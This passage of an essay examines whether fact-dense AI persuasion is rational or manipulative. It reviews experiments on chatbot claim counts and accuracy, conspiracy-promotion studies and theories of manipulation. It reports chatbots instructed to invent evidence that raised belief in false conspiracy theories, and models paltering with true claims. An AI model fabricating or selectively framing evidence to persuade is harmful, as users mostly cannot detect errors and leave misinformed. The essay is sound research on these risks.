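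The researchers' estimate for the concise version is more informative than that threshold suggests. They estimate that the concise chatbot did 2.7 points better than the baseline, with a 95% interval from 1.5 points worse to 6.9 points better. A loss as large as 4.2 points is therefore unlikely, and a loss of 1.4 is barely inside the interval. So either the cut was too small to matter much, or claims persuade less in arguments about conspiracy theories than in arguments about policy.

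The second possibility is plausible. Whether the moon landing happened is a question of fact, and a participant who believes it was faked because the flag seemed to wave may need only one good explanation of the flag. A rent cap, by contrast, has costs and benefits, so each new figure could add a little weight to one side. In the conspiracy experiments, the chatbot was also given the participant's reasons before it wrote anything, so it could put its best rebuttal first and leave out the rest.

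The two chatbots also cut different things. The concise chatbot, told to be brief, dropped most of its friendly remarks but kept most of its evidence, and it still had almost 200 words for each reply. The constrained AI had about 55 words, too few for the evidence it had been using even if it cut every pleasantry. It also replied more slowly than the concise chatbot, and the delay may have reduced its effect.

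The size of the cut and the experiment's limited power probably explain why the results differ, and topic and delay could reasonably account for any remaining difference. Both results fit diminishing returns, so the last dozen claims in the rent conversation may burden the recipient's attention while gaining the campaign group very little.

### More claims, fewer of them true

The evidence on whether the facts are accurate is less favorable to the standard argument. For the 2025 experiments on political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI model with web search rate the accuracy of the chatbots' claims. Its ratings correlated strongly with those of professional fact-checkers (0.84). It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not.

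More persuasive prompts and training sometimes came with a large loss of accuracy. With the information prompt, the share of accurate claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Using a reward model lowered the accuracy of open models by only 2.2 percentage points. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would make about 22 claims per conversation, and that almost 30% of them would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

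The information prompt lowered the share of GPT-4o's claims that were accurate but raised the number of accurate claims, because it increased the total from fewer than ten per conversation to more than 25. At the accuracy rates above, accurate claims roughly doubled, from at most eight to 15 or more, and inaccurate claims at least quadrupled, from about two to more than nine. Both increases could explain why the prompt worked so well.

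To test whether false claims were helping, the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. Its persuasive effect fell by 0.73 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Across all conditions, they also found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims. They think the inaccuracy is probably a by-product of asking for so many claims.

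That seems likely, but the fabrication test was weak. Telling the model to fabricate raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of much heavier fabrication.

### People rarely notice

The 2026 comparison with human experts is more worrying. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions, while the number of all claims accounted for 89%. If only true claims persuaded people, the count of accurate claims should have been the better predictor. With only 13 conditions, the exact gap doesn't mean much, but its direction counts against the view that accuracy does the persuading.

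Recipients also rated their persuaders after each conversation. Their sense that a persuader had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Their feeling of having learned a lot was linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. People left some of these conversations believing they were better informed when they had picked up several errors.

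This isn't very surprising, because few people know what share of income the tenants in their city spend on rent, so most couldn't tell a false figure of 41% from a true figure of 36%. In a 14-minute chat, people have to judge a claim by how plausible it sounds, and language models are good at writing plausible claims.

Questions with known answers allow a cleaner test. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. In some conditions the assistant always argued for the right answer, and in others always for the wrong one. When people found out after each conversation whether they had been right, they learned quickly, relying on the consistently right assistant 67% of the time and the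 consistently wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%. Jones and colleagues do not consider that difference real.

The researchers found an advantage for true answers only when people had been very confident to begin with. This may be partly because the questions were hard. In a trial run, people got 47% right, about the same as chance, so most of them had little knowledge to test an argument against. But people often know as little about policy disputes, and they get even less feedback. In the rent conversation, for example, nobody says afterwards which claims were wrong.

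AI may also have a particular advantage over people when it argues for something false. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes two studies in which AI models and paid human persuaders steered people towards either correct or incorrect answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the humans at both, while DeepSeek v3 beat them only at steering people towards incorrect answers.

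### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The most direct comparison of true and false persuasion is *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The same kind of chatbot then argued either for the theory or against it. According to an automated fact-check, about nine in ten of the theories were false. The consent form warned everyone that information in the study might not be accurate.

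The first three studies used versions of GPT-4o. The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence in the first two studies but required it to use only accurate and truthful arguments in the third.

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when it argued against (points) | False claims when arguing for / against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% / 11.8% |
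| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% / 4.5% |
| Standard, accurate claims only | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% / 4.0% |

When allowed to lie, the chatbot promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it debunked them. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after a conversation full of fabricated evidence. In the first study, people rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5). They also reported hearing more new information in the arguments for them, presumably because nobody had heard the invented facts before.

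Large changes in belief were more common after debunking than after promotion, which the averages don't show. In the first study, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promotion moved only 7% that far. False arguments persuaded many people that the theory might be true, while true arguments persuaded a smaller group to give it up almost entirely.

When told to be accurate, the model debunked conspiracy theories about as well as before, but its ability to promote them fell by roughly two-thirds. Part of this drop came from the roughly 15% of promotion conversations in which the model did not really argue for the theory, often because it began laying out accurate information and ended up arguing against it. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it had about 64% of the standard version's effect.

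So false claims do seem to help when the truth is mostly on the other side. The share of false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9% here but hardly changed in the fabrication test on political issues, which could explain why the two results look at odds. Political issues also tend to have plenty of true facts on both sides, so a persuader gains less by making up false ones. The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers recruited for each study separately, the people in the third study were about 11 years younger on average, and a model that has to be truthful may also write less confidently.

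The remaining 64% matters just as much for the standard argument, because the chatbot could still move people towards a false belief with claims that were nearly all accurate. In the second study, the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 11.5 points. Costello and colleagues suggest that the model was paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. It could stress suggestive facts, leave out context or put true claims side by side to imply something untrue.

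The fourth study gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, with 41% of its claims false. Grok 4 raised it by 20.9 points, with 82% false, and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1 points, with 89% false. The most persuasive of these three models had the smallest share of false claims, but three models that differ in many ways can't establish a rule. GPT-5.2 mostly did not follow the instruction and argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

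Correcting the false claims afterward may limit the damage from this kind of persuasion. After the promoting conversations, the researchers told people that the AI might have misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted the false claims. In the first study, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the promoting conversations. The participant who had reached 99% confidence about chemicals from aircraft finished at 10%. Such a correction is much harder to arrange outside an experiment because nobody has a transcript of what the first chatbot said.

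People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth study, they wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Debunking cut the share who would post in support of their theory by 23.9 percentage points. Promotion with Claude or Grok raised it by less than nine points, which could be due to chance. Someone who has come to think a theory is probably true may still suspect that repeating it would be embarrassing.

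### Premise 3 after the experiments

The experiments support part of premise 3, the claim that fact-dense AI argument works by supplying relevant, accurate facts. A chatbot's messages lose most of their effect when the evidence and reasoning are taken out, which is hard to explain if people are responding only to a fluent machine or a friendly tone. Relevance also seems to matter, at least for conspiracy theories, where rebuttals aimed at a person's own reasons were associated with larger changes in belief but the number of specific facts was not.

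Persuasion doesn't always depend on accurate facts. People respond to what they take to be facts, and in a short conversation they mostly can't tell which ones are true. A false claim is not a reason under Mitchell and Douglas's definition, so a chatbot that convinces someone with invented eviction figures has not rationally persuaded them, even if they thought hard about every figure.

A defender of the standard argument can fairly reply that it covers only conversations whose facts are accurate and relevant, but this restriction excludes more real conversations than it might seem. If a chatbot's claims are right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, only about 15% of its 37-claim conversations would contain no false claims. At 99% accuracy, about 69% would. Errors probably cluster in some conversations, so the true shares would be somewhat higher, but a longer list of claims is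 still more likely to include a false one.

One false claim among 37 needn't discredit the whole conversation, since the recipient may have been persuaded by the true ones. People also accept most of what they know on someone else's word, and it isn't irrational to believe a source that is usually right. But recipients in these experiments believed unreliable sources just as readily. If the rent chatbot is accurate, the credit belongs to whoever built it and wrote its prompt, because the recipient would have believed a less honest version too. Hackenburg and colleagues make the same argument about persuasive AI in general. The truth-only instruction and the behaviour of GPT-5.2 show that developers and operators can do a good deal about accuracy if they want to.

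The 37 claims in the rent conversation are assumed to be accurate, so they can count as reasons if they bear on whether the cap is a good idea. Several of them may have changed the recipient's mind. But a recipient can also take in true, relevant facts without thinking much about any of them.

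## How deeply people process a fact-dense argument

Social psychologists have spent about half a century testing whether people think about a persuasive message or merely react to it. According to the two dominant theories in this research, the same message can persuade two people in different ways, depending on how much each of them thinks about it. Under both theories, a long list of arguments can persuade even someone who has hardly considered their content.

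### The elaboration likelihood model

In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) assume that people want correct attitudes but vary in how much effort they can or will put into forming them. If the US Treasury Secretary proposes a tax reform, for example, one person might go to the library, talk to tax lawyers and work out their own bill under the new rules. Another might support the plan because the Secretary seems credible, or reject it because any tax increase is unacceptable to them. Processing depth is a continuum from no thought about the arguments to careful thought about every one of them.

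Motivation and ability determine where on the continuum a person falls. People are more motivated when the topic affects them personally or when they enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Ability depends on factors such as distraction, prior knowledge and how easy the message is to understand. Careful thought takes both, so a tenant whose rent is about to go up may badly want to reach the right view on a rent cap but know too little about housing to judge what a chatbot says about it.

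In the model, people follow the central route when motivation and ability are both high. They compare the arguments with what they already know and have thoughts of their own in response. Their attitude moves towards the message if those thoughts are mostly favourable, and can move away from it if they are mostly unfavourable. When either motivation or ability is low, people follow the peripheral route, where a heuristic cue or a pleasant association shapes their attitude.

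Petty and Cacioppo list the number of arguments as a peripheral cue, along with attractive and expert sources. But they think the same feature of a message can be an argument for one person, be a cue for another, and change how hard a third person thinks. So the 37 claims in the rent conversation could be arguments to one recipient and a cue to another.

According to the model, attitudes that people form by thinking about arguments should also last longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behaviour better than attitudes based on cues.

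### The heuristic-systematic model

The other theory comes from *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980). Systematic processing is close to the central route, but heuristic processing is narrower than the peripheral route, because it involves applying a rule learned from experience, such as "experts are usually right". Someone who comes to like a candidate because of the music in a campaign advertisement has followed the peripheral route without applying any rule. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) describes the rule that matters most for fact-dense argument, which is that longer messages tend to be better supported. A person applying it will find a long message more convincing than a short one, and will mostly miss differences in argument quality, because noticing those takes careful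 reading.

The two theories also differ on how careful and careless processing combine. In the elaboration likelihood model, cues matter relatively less as people look harder at the arguments. In later work with Akiva Liberman and Alice Eagly, Chaiken emphasised that people can process carefully and carelessly at the same time. The rule of thumb and the content may each add to persuasion, the content may override the rule, or the rule may affect how someone interprets ambiguous content. Chaiken and colleagues also proposed that people stop thinking once they feel as confident as they need to be. A recipient of the rent conversation could therefore read the first two replies closely, feel sure enough, and then rely on the length of the other four.

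### Three arguments or nine

Much of the early evidence comes from studies in which students read about exam policies. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, gave undergraduates a message in favour of a compulsory comprehensive exam in their final year, which most of them disliked. Some students believed the exam could start the following year and so affect them, and others believed it was ten years away. Students who might have to sit the exam responded mainly to the strength of the arguments, while the others responded mainly to whether the source was an expert.

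Petty and Cacioppo then applied the same idea to the number of arguments in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984), which reports two experiments with undergraduates. In the first, students read three strong arguments, three weak ones, or all six. Uninvolved students agreed most after reading all six, although half the arguments were weak. Involved students found the six no more convincing than the three strong ones.

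The first experiment mixed number with quality, since the longest message was also the only one that combined strong and weak arguments. The second experiment separated them. Students read either three or nine arguments for the exam, and the arguments were either all strong or all weak. Catapano, in *15 reasons you should read this article!*, a summary of research on the number of arguments, describes the results like this:

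| Students | Arguments | Effect of reading nine instead of three |
|---|---|---|
| Uninvolved | Strong | More agreement |
| Uninvolved | Weak | More agreement |
| Involved | Strong | More agreement |
| Involved | Weak | Less agreement |

Three of the four groups agreed more when there were more arguments. When the arguments were strong, adding more worked equally well on careful and careless readers, so only the weak arguments could distinguish the two. The experiments on AI persuasion that link the number of claims to attitude change did not vary how strong the claims were, so they cannot show how carefully people read them.

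The strong arguments in this line of research typically cited statistics and other data, while the weak ones relied on quotations, opinions and personal examples. This makes the results hard to apply to chatbots, because a chatbot told to use facts produces claims that all look like the strong kind, whether or not they bear much on the conclusion. A reader who has learned to associate statistics with good arguments might respond to the mere presence of statistics while feeling that they are reading carefully.

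Chaiken's 1980 experiment shows that an effect of the number of arguments reveals little by itself about how carefully people read. Students read either two or six arguments from a likeable or an unlikeable communicator. Those who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments, whether or not they liked the communicator. Those who did not expect to discuss it responded to likeability, not to the number of arguments. So the number of arguments affected only the careful readers, the opposite of what the cue explanation predicts. The likely reason is that careless readers had an easier cue in likeability, while careful readers had four more arguments to weigh.

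More arguments can also put people off. In three experiments, Catapano, Mohamed Hussein and Zakary Tormala asked people to judge endorsements of a coffee brand and reviews of a restaurant. Reviewers who gave many reasons seemed more expert than those who gave few, but also more biased, and the two impressions largely cancelled out. In the third experiment, with 969 people, participants said on average that about 3.3 reviews of one restaurant by the same person would be too many. If the number of arguments works as a cue in AI conversations, suspicion of bias must be weaker there. Perhaps people expect long answers in a conversation about policy, but don't expect one person to write many glowing reviews of the same restaurant.

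### How well the theories have held up

Results on involvement are less consistent than textbooks suggest. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* describes a 1987 experiment that compared nine arguments with three and made the topic matter to some students by letting them vote on the questions in their own final exam. Neither the number of arguments nor its interaction with involvement had a significant effect. The arguments were of middling quality, which could explain why their number didn't affect involved students, but it should still have affected uninvolved ones. *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion*, a dissertation, calls earlier results on involvement "somewhat unstable". In one of its two experiments, involvement made students more sensitive to argument strength only if they said they knew little about the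 topic.

Part of the trouble is that researchers have used "involvement" to mean different things. Johnson and Eagly sorted the research into separate traditions in a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. When a topic affected people's own prospects, involvement made strong arguments more persuasive and, less consistently, made weak arguments less persuasive. When a topic touched on people's values, involvement mostly made them harder to persuade. A tenant may care a great deal about a rent cap because it affects their rent, and a committed libertarian may care just as much because it touches on their values. Only the tenant's involvement resembles that of the students who might have had to sit the exam.

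Christopher Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis broadly supported the central prediction, that argument quality matters more when people think more. The average effect in published studies seems to have been substantial. *Think Unique*, which planned an experiment with the same exam proposal, took the typical effect to be a correlation of about 0.4. But the published average will be too high if journals preferred positive results, and the largest replication attempts found much smaller effects.

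Those attempts concerned need for cognition. In the original 1983 study, as Macmillan's *Need for Cognition* summarises it, students who liked to think deeply favoured the exam more when the arguments for it were strong, and the strength of the arguments made less difference to other students. Ebersole and colleagues reran the experiment at about 20 universities for *Many Labs 3* (2016), which repeated several well-known studies, and did not find the effect. Luttrell, Petty and Xu replied in 2017 that the replication had departed from the original in ways that should matter under the theory. They ran both procedures side by side and found the effect with their own but not with the Many Labs version.

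Ebersole and colleagues then tested that reply with 1,219 people at nine sites. The effect appeared again with the procedure Luttrell and colleagues had recommended, but it was much smaller, and the researchers could not confirm that this procedure worked better than their own. People who think more probably do respond more to argument quality, but the difference is small and easy to miss. These studies concern a personality trait, not the number of arguments. The 1984 result rests on much smaller samples and has no replication on this scale.

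### What counts as a strong argument

A more basic objection is to defining a strong argument by the favourable thoughts it prompts. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) reports communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe's complaint that this definition protects the model from being proved wrong. If a supposedly strong argument did not move careful readers, a defender could always say that it had not been strong. The finding that careful readers prefer strong arguments then comes close to finding that people who think favourable thoughts end up with favourable attitudes.

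Even solid evidence that people think hard about each claim an AI makes would not show whether they can recognise a good one. This is a serious gap when judging whether the influence is legitimate.

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) credit the two models with advancing the study of persuasion but reject the idea that there are two kinds of processing. They argue that people always draw a conclusion from evidence using a rule that links the two. Both "a cap cut evictions in a similar town, so it would probably cut them here" and "an expert favours the cap, so it is probably a good idea" have this form. They say the older experiments made cues short and simple and arguments long and complicated, so the apparent difference between cues and arguments was a difference in difficulty. A long, complicated description of the source should therefore also matter mainly to people who are motivated to work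 through it.

Petty and Cacioppo can answer that their model already lets one feature play several roles, and the two sides make similar predictions in most ordinary cases. The dispute matters here because the term "heuristic cue" can suggest that people who rely on one aren't reasoning. If Kruglanski and Thompson are right, a recipient who is impressed by 37 claims is reasoning from simple evidence, and critics have to explain what is wrong with that evidence.

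### Three ways that more claims could persuade

The three explanations of the claim-count effect that Hackenburg and colleagues could not separate have different implications for the rent conversation.

The simplest explanation of why fact-dense arguments persuade is that each claim adds a little weight. People read a figure on evictions, then one on rents, and their support rises with each. If so, stronger claims should add more, irrelevant ones should add almost nothing, and a long list of good claims should persuade people more when they have more time to think. However, *The paradox of argument strength* reports four experiments on political and health topics in which adding clearly weak arguments to a strong one made the message less persuasive, as if people were averaging the arguments instead of adding them up. So a chatbot that moves on to weak claims after using its best ones might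 become less persuasive.

Another possibility is that one claim has to fit. A recipient may care only about whether landlords would stop doing repairs, and a longer list is more likely to mention repairs. Suppose that each claim independently has a 5% chance of being the one that matters to a given person. The chance that a list of *n* claims contains at least one of these is then

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

That is about 23% for 5 claims, 46% for 12 and 85% for 37. Most recipients would change their minds because of one or two claims and forget the rest. A persuader who knew which claim to use could leave out the others.

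The third explanation is that people use the number of claims as a heuristic cue to an argument's strength. If so, weak claims should persuade people in a hurry about as well as strong ones do. When people have time to examine the claims, a long list of weak ones should be no more persuasive than a short list, or even less.

The diminishing returns in the 2026 experiments don't show which of these explanations is right. Overlapping claims would produce that pattern, and so would the formula above. It would also appear if people treated the number of claims as a cue, because 37 claims do not look three times as impressive as 12.

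Other evidence is mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among recipients who knew less about the issue (7.0 percentage points at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 at the 75th). The cue explanation predicts this, because people who know little are less able to judge content, but they also have more to learn from true claims. The conspiracy experiments support the idea that people are persuaded by one claim that fits them, because rebutting a person's own reasons was associated with larger changes in belief, while the number of specific facts was not. But telling a chatbot what a recipient thought about a political issue barely made it more persuasive, although this should have helped it find such a claim. Each explanation could also be true of different people, or of one person at different points in a conversation.

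### An experiment that could separate them

An experiment would have to independently vary the number of claims, their quality and the time recipients have to think. A chatbot could argue for the rent cap with either 12 or 37 true claims. In half the conversations the claims would be strong, and in the other half they would be accurate but barely relevant, like the number of tenants in the city. Independent judges would rate how well each claim supports the cap, so that the measure of quality did not depend on how recipients reacted. To vary the time, the software could remove each reply after a short interval, or keep it on the screen and block the recipient's next message for two minutes. Neutral wording would fill out the shorter lists so that all replies had the same number of words.

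The explanations predict different effects of going from 12 claims to 37:

| Claims and time | If each claim adds weight | If one claim has to fit | If number is only a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, little time | Some gain | Some gain | Large gain |
| Strong, ample time | Larger gain | Larger gain | Smaller gain |
| Weak, little time | Little or no gain | Little or no gain | Large gain |
| Weak, ample time | No gain, or a loss | No gain, or a loss | No gain, or a loss |

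The condition where people read weak claims in a hurry is the most informative. If 37 barely relevant facts change these readers' views much more than 12 do, the readers are responding to something other than what the facts support.

The table does not distinguish the first two explanations, so the experiment needs one more comparison. Before the conversation, recipients would say which considerations about housing matter most to them. Some would then get a 12-claim list that addresses their top consideration. If persuasion depends on one claim fitting the recipient's concerns, these short lists should persuade almost as well as 37 claims chosen without that information. If every claim adds to the effect, the short lists should still persuade much less.

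The key test is whether extra time changes the effect of number, and detecting such a change would take a large study. If ratings vary with a standard deviation of 18 points after allowing for people's starting attitudes, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point change requires about 2,500 people in each condition, or 20,000 across the eight main ones. Psychologists in the 1980s could not have run such a study with student volunteers, but the 2025 experiments on political persuasion had nearly four times as many participants.

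### How long the changes last

Until someone runs an experiment like this, the main indirect evidence on how deeply people process these arguments is how long their attitude changes last. In the 2025 research, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants one month after a conversation with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. In September 2026, they also recontacted participants from their comparison of AI with human experts, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, and 2,782 rated the same policies again.

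| Persuader | Effect right after the conversation (pp) | Effect 5–10 months later (pp) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |
| Human | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |

The AI's remaining effect was small but detectable, while the human persuaders' could easily have been zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared for both AI and canvassers after about four and a half months.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to evaluate its claims and think of counterarguments. If so, under the elaboration likelihood model, the AI's effects should have faded faster than the human persuaders' effects, but they didn't. The effects were also still present months later, which the researchers say would be unlikely if people had merely clicked through the survey or given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

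The comparison of how much of each effect lasted is too imprecise to be evidence of deep processing. The uncertainty interval for the human persuaders' later effect runs from −1.1 to 1.9 points, so the share that lasted could be anywhere from nothing to about a quarter. The AI's interval runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, which allows a share of roughly 3% to 26%. The data are compatible with the AI's effects having faded faster than the human persuaders', more slowly, or at the same rate.

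The model also predicts that carefully considered attitudes last longer than others, but it gives no benchmark for judging whether 14% after several months is a sign of careful thought or 5% a sign of its absence. A person may weigh a claim about evictions thoroughly, change their mind, and drift back over the following months as friends and newspapers supply the other side. Someone else may adopt a view because of a cue and keep it for years because nobody challenges it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that the fall in belief after the original AI conversations about conspiracy theories had not shrunk after two months. Perhaps people thought harder in those conversations, or perhaps people come across news about housing and taxes more often than news about the moon landing.

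Behaviour is an equally ambiguous sign of how deeply people processed the argument. In the petition experiments, the fact-heavy prompt had a weaker effect on signing, which might suggest shallow processing if attitudes based on careful thought predict behaviour better. But most of the extra signatures came from existing supporters, so the total would depend little on how deeply the newly persuaded had thought.

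The most direct approach would be to ask people soon after the conversation to write down what they had been thinking, as the older experiments did, and check whether they could explain any of the claims in their own words. Someone persuaded by the eviction figure should at least remember that the conversation included one.

### Shallow processing can be reasonable

Even if the results eventually show that many recipients respond to the number of claims, that would not show that they are irrational. Petty and Cacioppo compare the peripheral route to a student who has not studied for a multiple-choice exam and picks answers by looking for patterns, using rules such as "a" is seldom correct. The rule may be poor, but they describe such answers as "not necessarily random or irrational". They also quote an earlier paper by Miller and colleagues, which suggests that it may be irrational to scrutinise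 every message one disagrees with, because there are so many and people have other things to do.

Careful thought doesn't guarantee a rational result either. The student who did study can still misremember the material or reason badly from it. Petty and Cacioppo allow for biased processing, in which people think hard but mainly in the direction their existing attitude favours. A committed opponent of rent control might examine all 37 claims closely and find a reason to dismiss each one.

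Whether the recipient responds rationally is also a separate question from how the campaign group treated them. The chatbot offered 37 claims about evictions, household moves and incomes as reasons for the cap, but it did not offer the number of claims as a reason. If that number is good evidence, a recipient moved only by it may be making a sensible guess, but this is still not rational persuasion as Mitchell and Douglas define it.

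## What manipulation is, and whether fact-dense argument fits

Influence can fall short of rational persuasion without being manipulation. Someone who wears a suit to a job interview wants to make an impression that one day's clothes hardly justify, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar example to show that some non-rational influence is innocent. McKenna describes a film about factory farming with almost no narration. The film contains no arguments, but viewers who change their minds because of what they see may be responding quite rationally. So even if the recipient in the rent conversation was persuaded mostly by the sheer number of claims, critics still have to show that the campaign group manipulated the recipient.

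Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, argues that developers need an appropriate concept of manipulation to build generative AI systems responsibly, but philosophers have not agreed on one. Their accounts differ on whether the rent conversation was manipulative, largely because some define manipulation by the recipient's thought process and others by the persuader's state of mind.

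### Bypassing or subverting reason

Probably the most common view is that manipulation always bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities. Gorin (2014) sets out this view in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* in order to reject it. Rational capacities are the abilities to revise beliefs logically, judge options by one's own values, adjust to new information and act on the result. An influence bypasses them if it doesn't engage them, and subverts them if it engages them but stops them from working properly.

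Subliminal advertising, as popularly imagined, is the clearest case of bypassing. A message flashes too briefly for viewers to notice but makes them want a Coke. Real subliminal advertising almost certainly doesn't work that well. As an example of subversion, Gorin describes officials who seek more power by frightening the public before proposing a security law. Frightened people give too much weight to safety, so the law passes with little opposition.

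The rent conversation does not bypass anyone's reason. Its 37 claims can only affect a person who reads them and draws a conclusion, even if that conclusion is just that an argument with so many facts must be right.

Subversion is harder to rule out, because a true statement can subvert someone's reasoning. In another of Gorin's cases, a 90-year-old patient demands an expensive treatment that her doctor does not want to give her. The doctor tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90% do. She decides that the treatment is too risky, though by her own values she should have wanted it. The number was accurate and relevant, but the doctor still subverted her reasoning by exploiting how people react to framing.

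So even on the account most favourable to the standard argument, true claims can be manipulative. The rent conversation would count as manipulation if its claims worked through a flaw like the one the doctor exploited. Treating many arguments as a sign of a strong case is probably not such a flaw, since it is often a sensible shortcut. Presenting claims faster than anyone can weigh them might be more likely to exploit one. But nothing in the description of the rent conversation shows that the recipient's reasoning broke down, so on this account the campaign group did not manipulate them.

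### Good reasons in a manipulator's hands

Gorin thinks that a person can manipulate someone using only good reasons and sound arguments. In one example, a presidential candidate cares only about global warming but knows that a climate campaign would lose. She finds out which policies voters like, argues for them persuasively and wins. She then pushes through climate measures that most of her voters oppose. Gorin lets us suppose that the popular policies were also the right ones, so the voters had good reasons to support her platform and acted on them. She still seems to have manipulated them.

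In another example, someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To earn your trust, they spend those months giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and claims you can easily verify. But then they have to leave the country, so they never tell the lie. You reasoned well throughout and had good grounds for trusting them. Still, if you later read about the plan in their diary, you could fairly say they had been manipulating you.

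According to Gorin, manipulators care whether a reason works, not whether it is good, so they will use good reasons whenever those work best. This applies to AI persuasion, since a campaign group that picks facts only because they did best in experiments would presumably have picked flattery if flattery had done better.

It is less clear that indifference makes Gorin's characters manipulative, because both also hide a plan. The voters don't know what the candidate wants from office, and you don't know about the lie. Radim Belohrad, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. On that reading, the hidden plan is the manipulation, and the good reasons conceal it. A barrister may make sound arguments for a client whose cause means nothing to her, but few people would call this manipulation, because everyone in court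 knows what her job is. Gorin's cases show that good reasons can be part of manipulation, but not that a persuader who is open about working for one side manipulates people by not caring whether the reasons are good.

In later work Gorin defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. By this definition, a campaign group is manipulating if it would have argued against the cap for a larger fee. It is not manipulating if it uses the 37 claims because it believes they are the reasons the cap is a good idea, even though the six replies could be identical in both cases.

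### Inducing a mistake

Robert Noggle's account has probably had the most influence on the recent debate. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulation as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them. A belief should be true, and people should attend to beliefs that are true and relevant. A desire should match what the person thinks they have most reason to do, and an emotion should suit the situation. In a 2025 book, Noggle restates the idea, describing manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty mental state or acting against one's own better judgement (akrasia).

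Noggle counts red herrings as manipulation even when they are true, because they direct a person's attention to something irrelevant. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, for example, Iago draws Othello's attention to things that Iago knows prove nothing about Desdemona's fidelity. Flooding someone with so much irrelevant information that they can't concentrate on what matters also counts as manipulation.

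A persuader can also get someone to give a relevant fact too much weight. Noggle imagines that Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat. It is Gretel's turn and she wants Lebanese food, but Hansel wants Chinese food and sulks. Gretel already knew what he wanted, so the sulking need not change her beliefs about his preferences. He is trying to get her to give his preference more weight than it should have on her night to choose.

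Dense factual argument could have this effect without any sulking. Suppose the rent chatbot lists twelve monthly eviction figures from the town with a similar cap. Before reading them, the recipient puts the odds that a cap would reduce evictions at 1 to 2, or a 33% chance. Together, the twelve figures should double those odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. A recipient who treats them as three separate pieces of evidence, each of which doubles the odds, ends at 8 to 2, or 80%. The recipient is then 30 percentage points too confident, even though every figure is true and relevant.

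For Noggle, whether this is manipulation depends on what the persuader was trying to do. It is manipulation if the campaign group wanted the months listed separately because it hoped people would over-count them, but not if the group thought that more detail was more honest, even though the recipient makes the same mistake in both cases.

The persuader's own standards also decide what counts as falling short, which is why Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls the account influencer-centred. Oddly, this means that a zealot who sincerely believes each eviction figure settles the matter can't manipulate anyone by overstating its importance. Jason Hanna and others avoid this result by using objective standards, but then someone has to decide how much weight twelve eviction figures deserve in a dispute about rent caps. Noggle concedes that nobody has a procedure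 for deciding what is relevant and that reasonable people often disagree about it. The persuasion experiments measure how far people moved, so they don't help decide how far the evidence should have moved them.

Some manipulation doesn't seem to involve a mistake. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes a terrible cook who tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. She believes nothing false. On Noggle's newer account, such pressure would work by getting people to act against their better judgement, but she could easily judge it best to eat a bad lunch to stop him from hurting himself. If so, the case is a serious counterexample to that account. It doesn't affect the rent conversation much, because the recipient loses nothing by disagreeing and can stop typing at any time.

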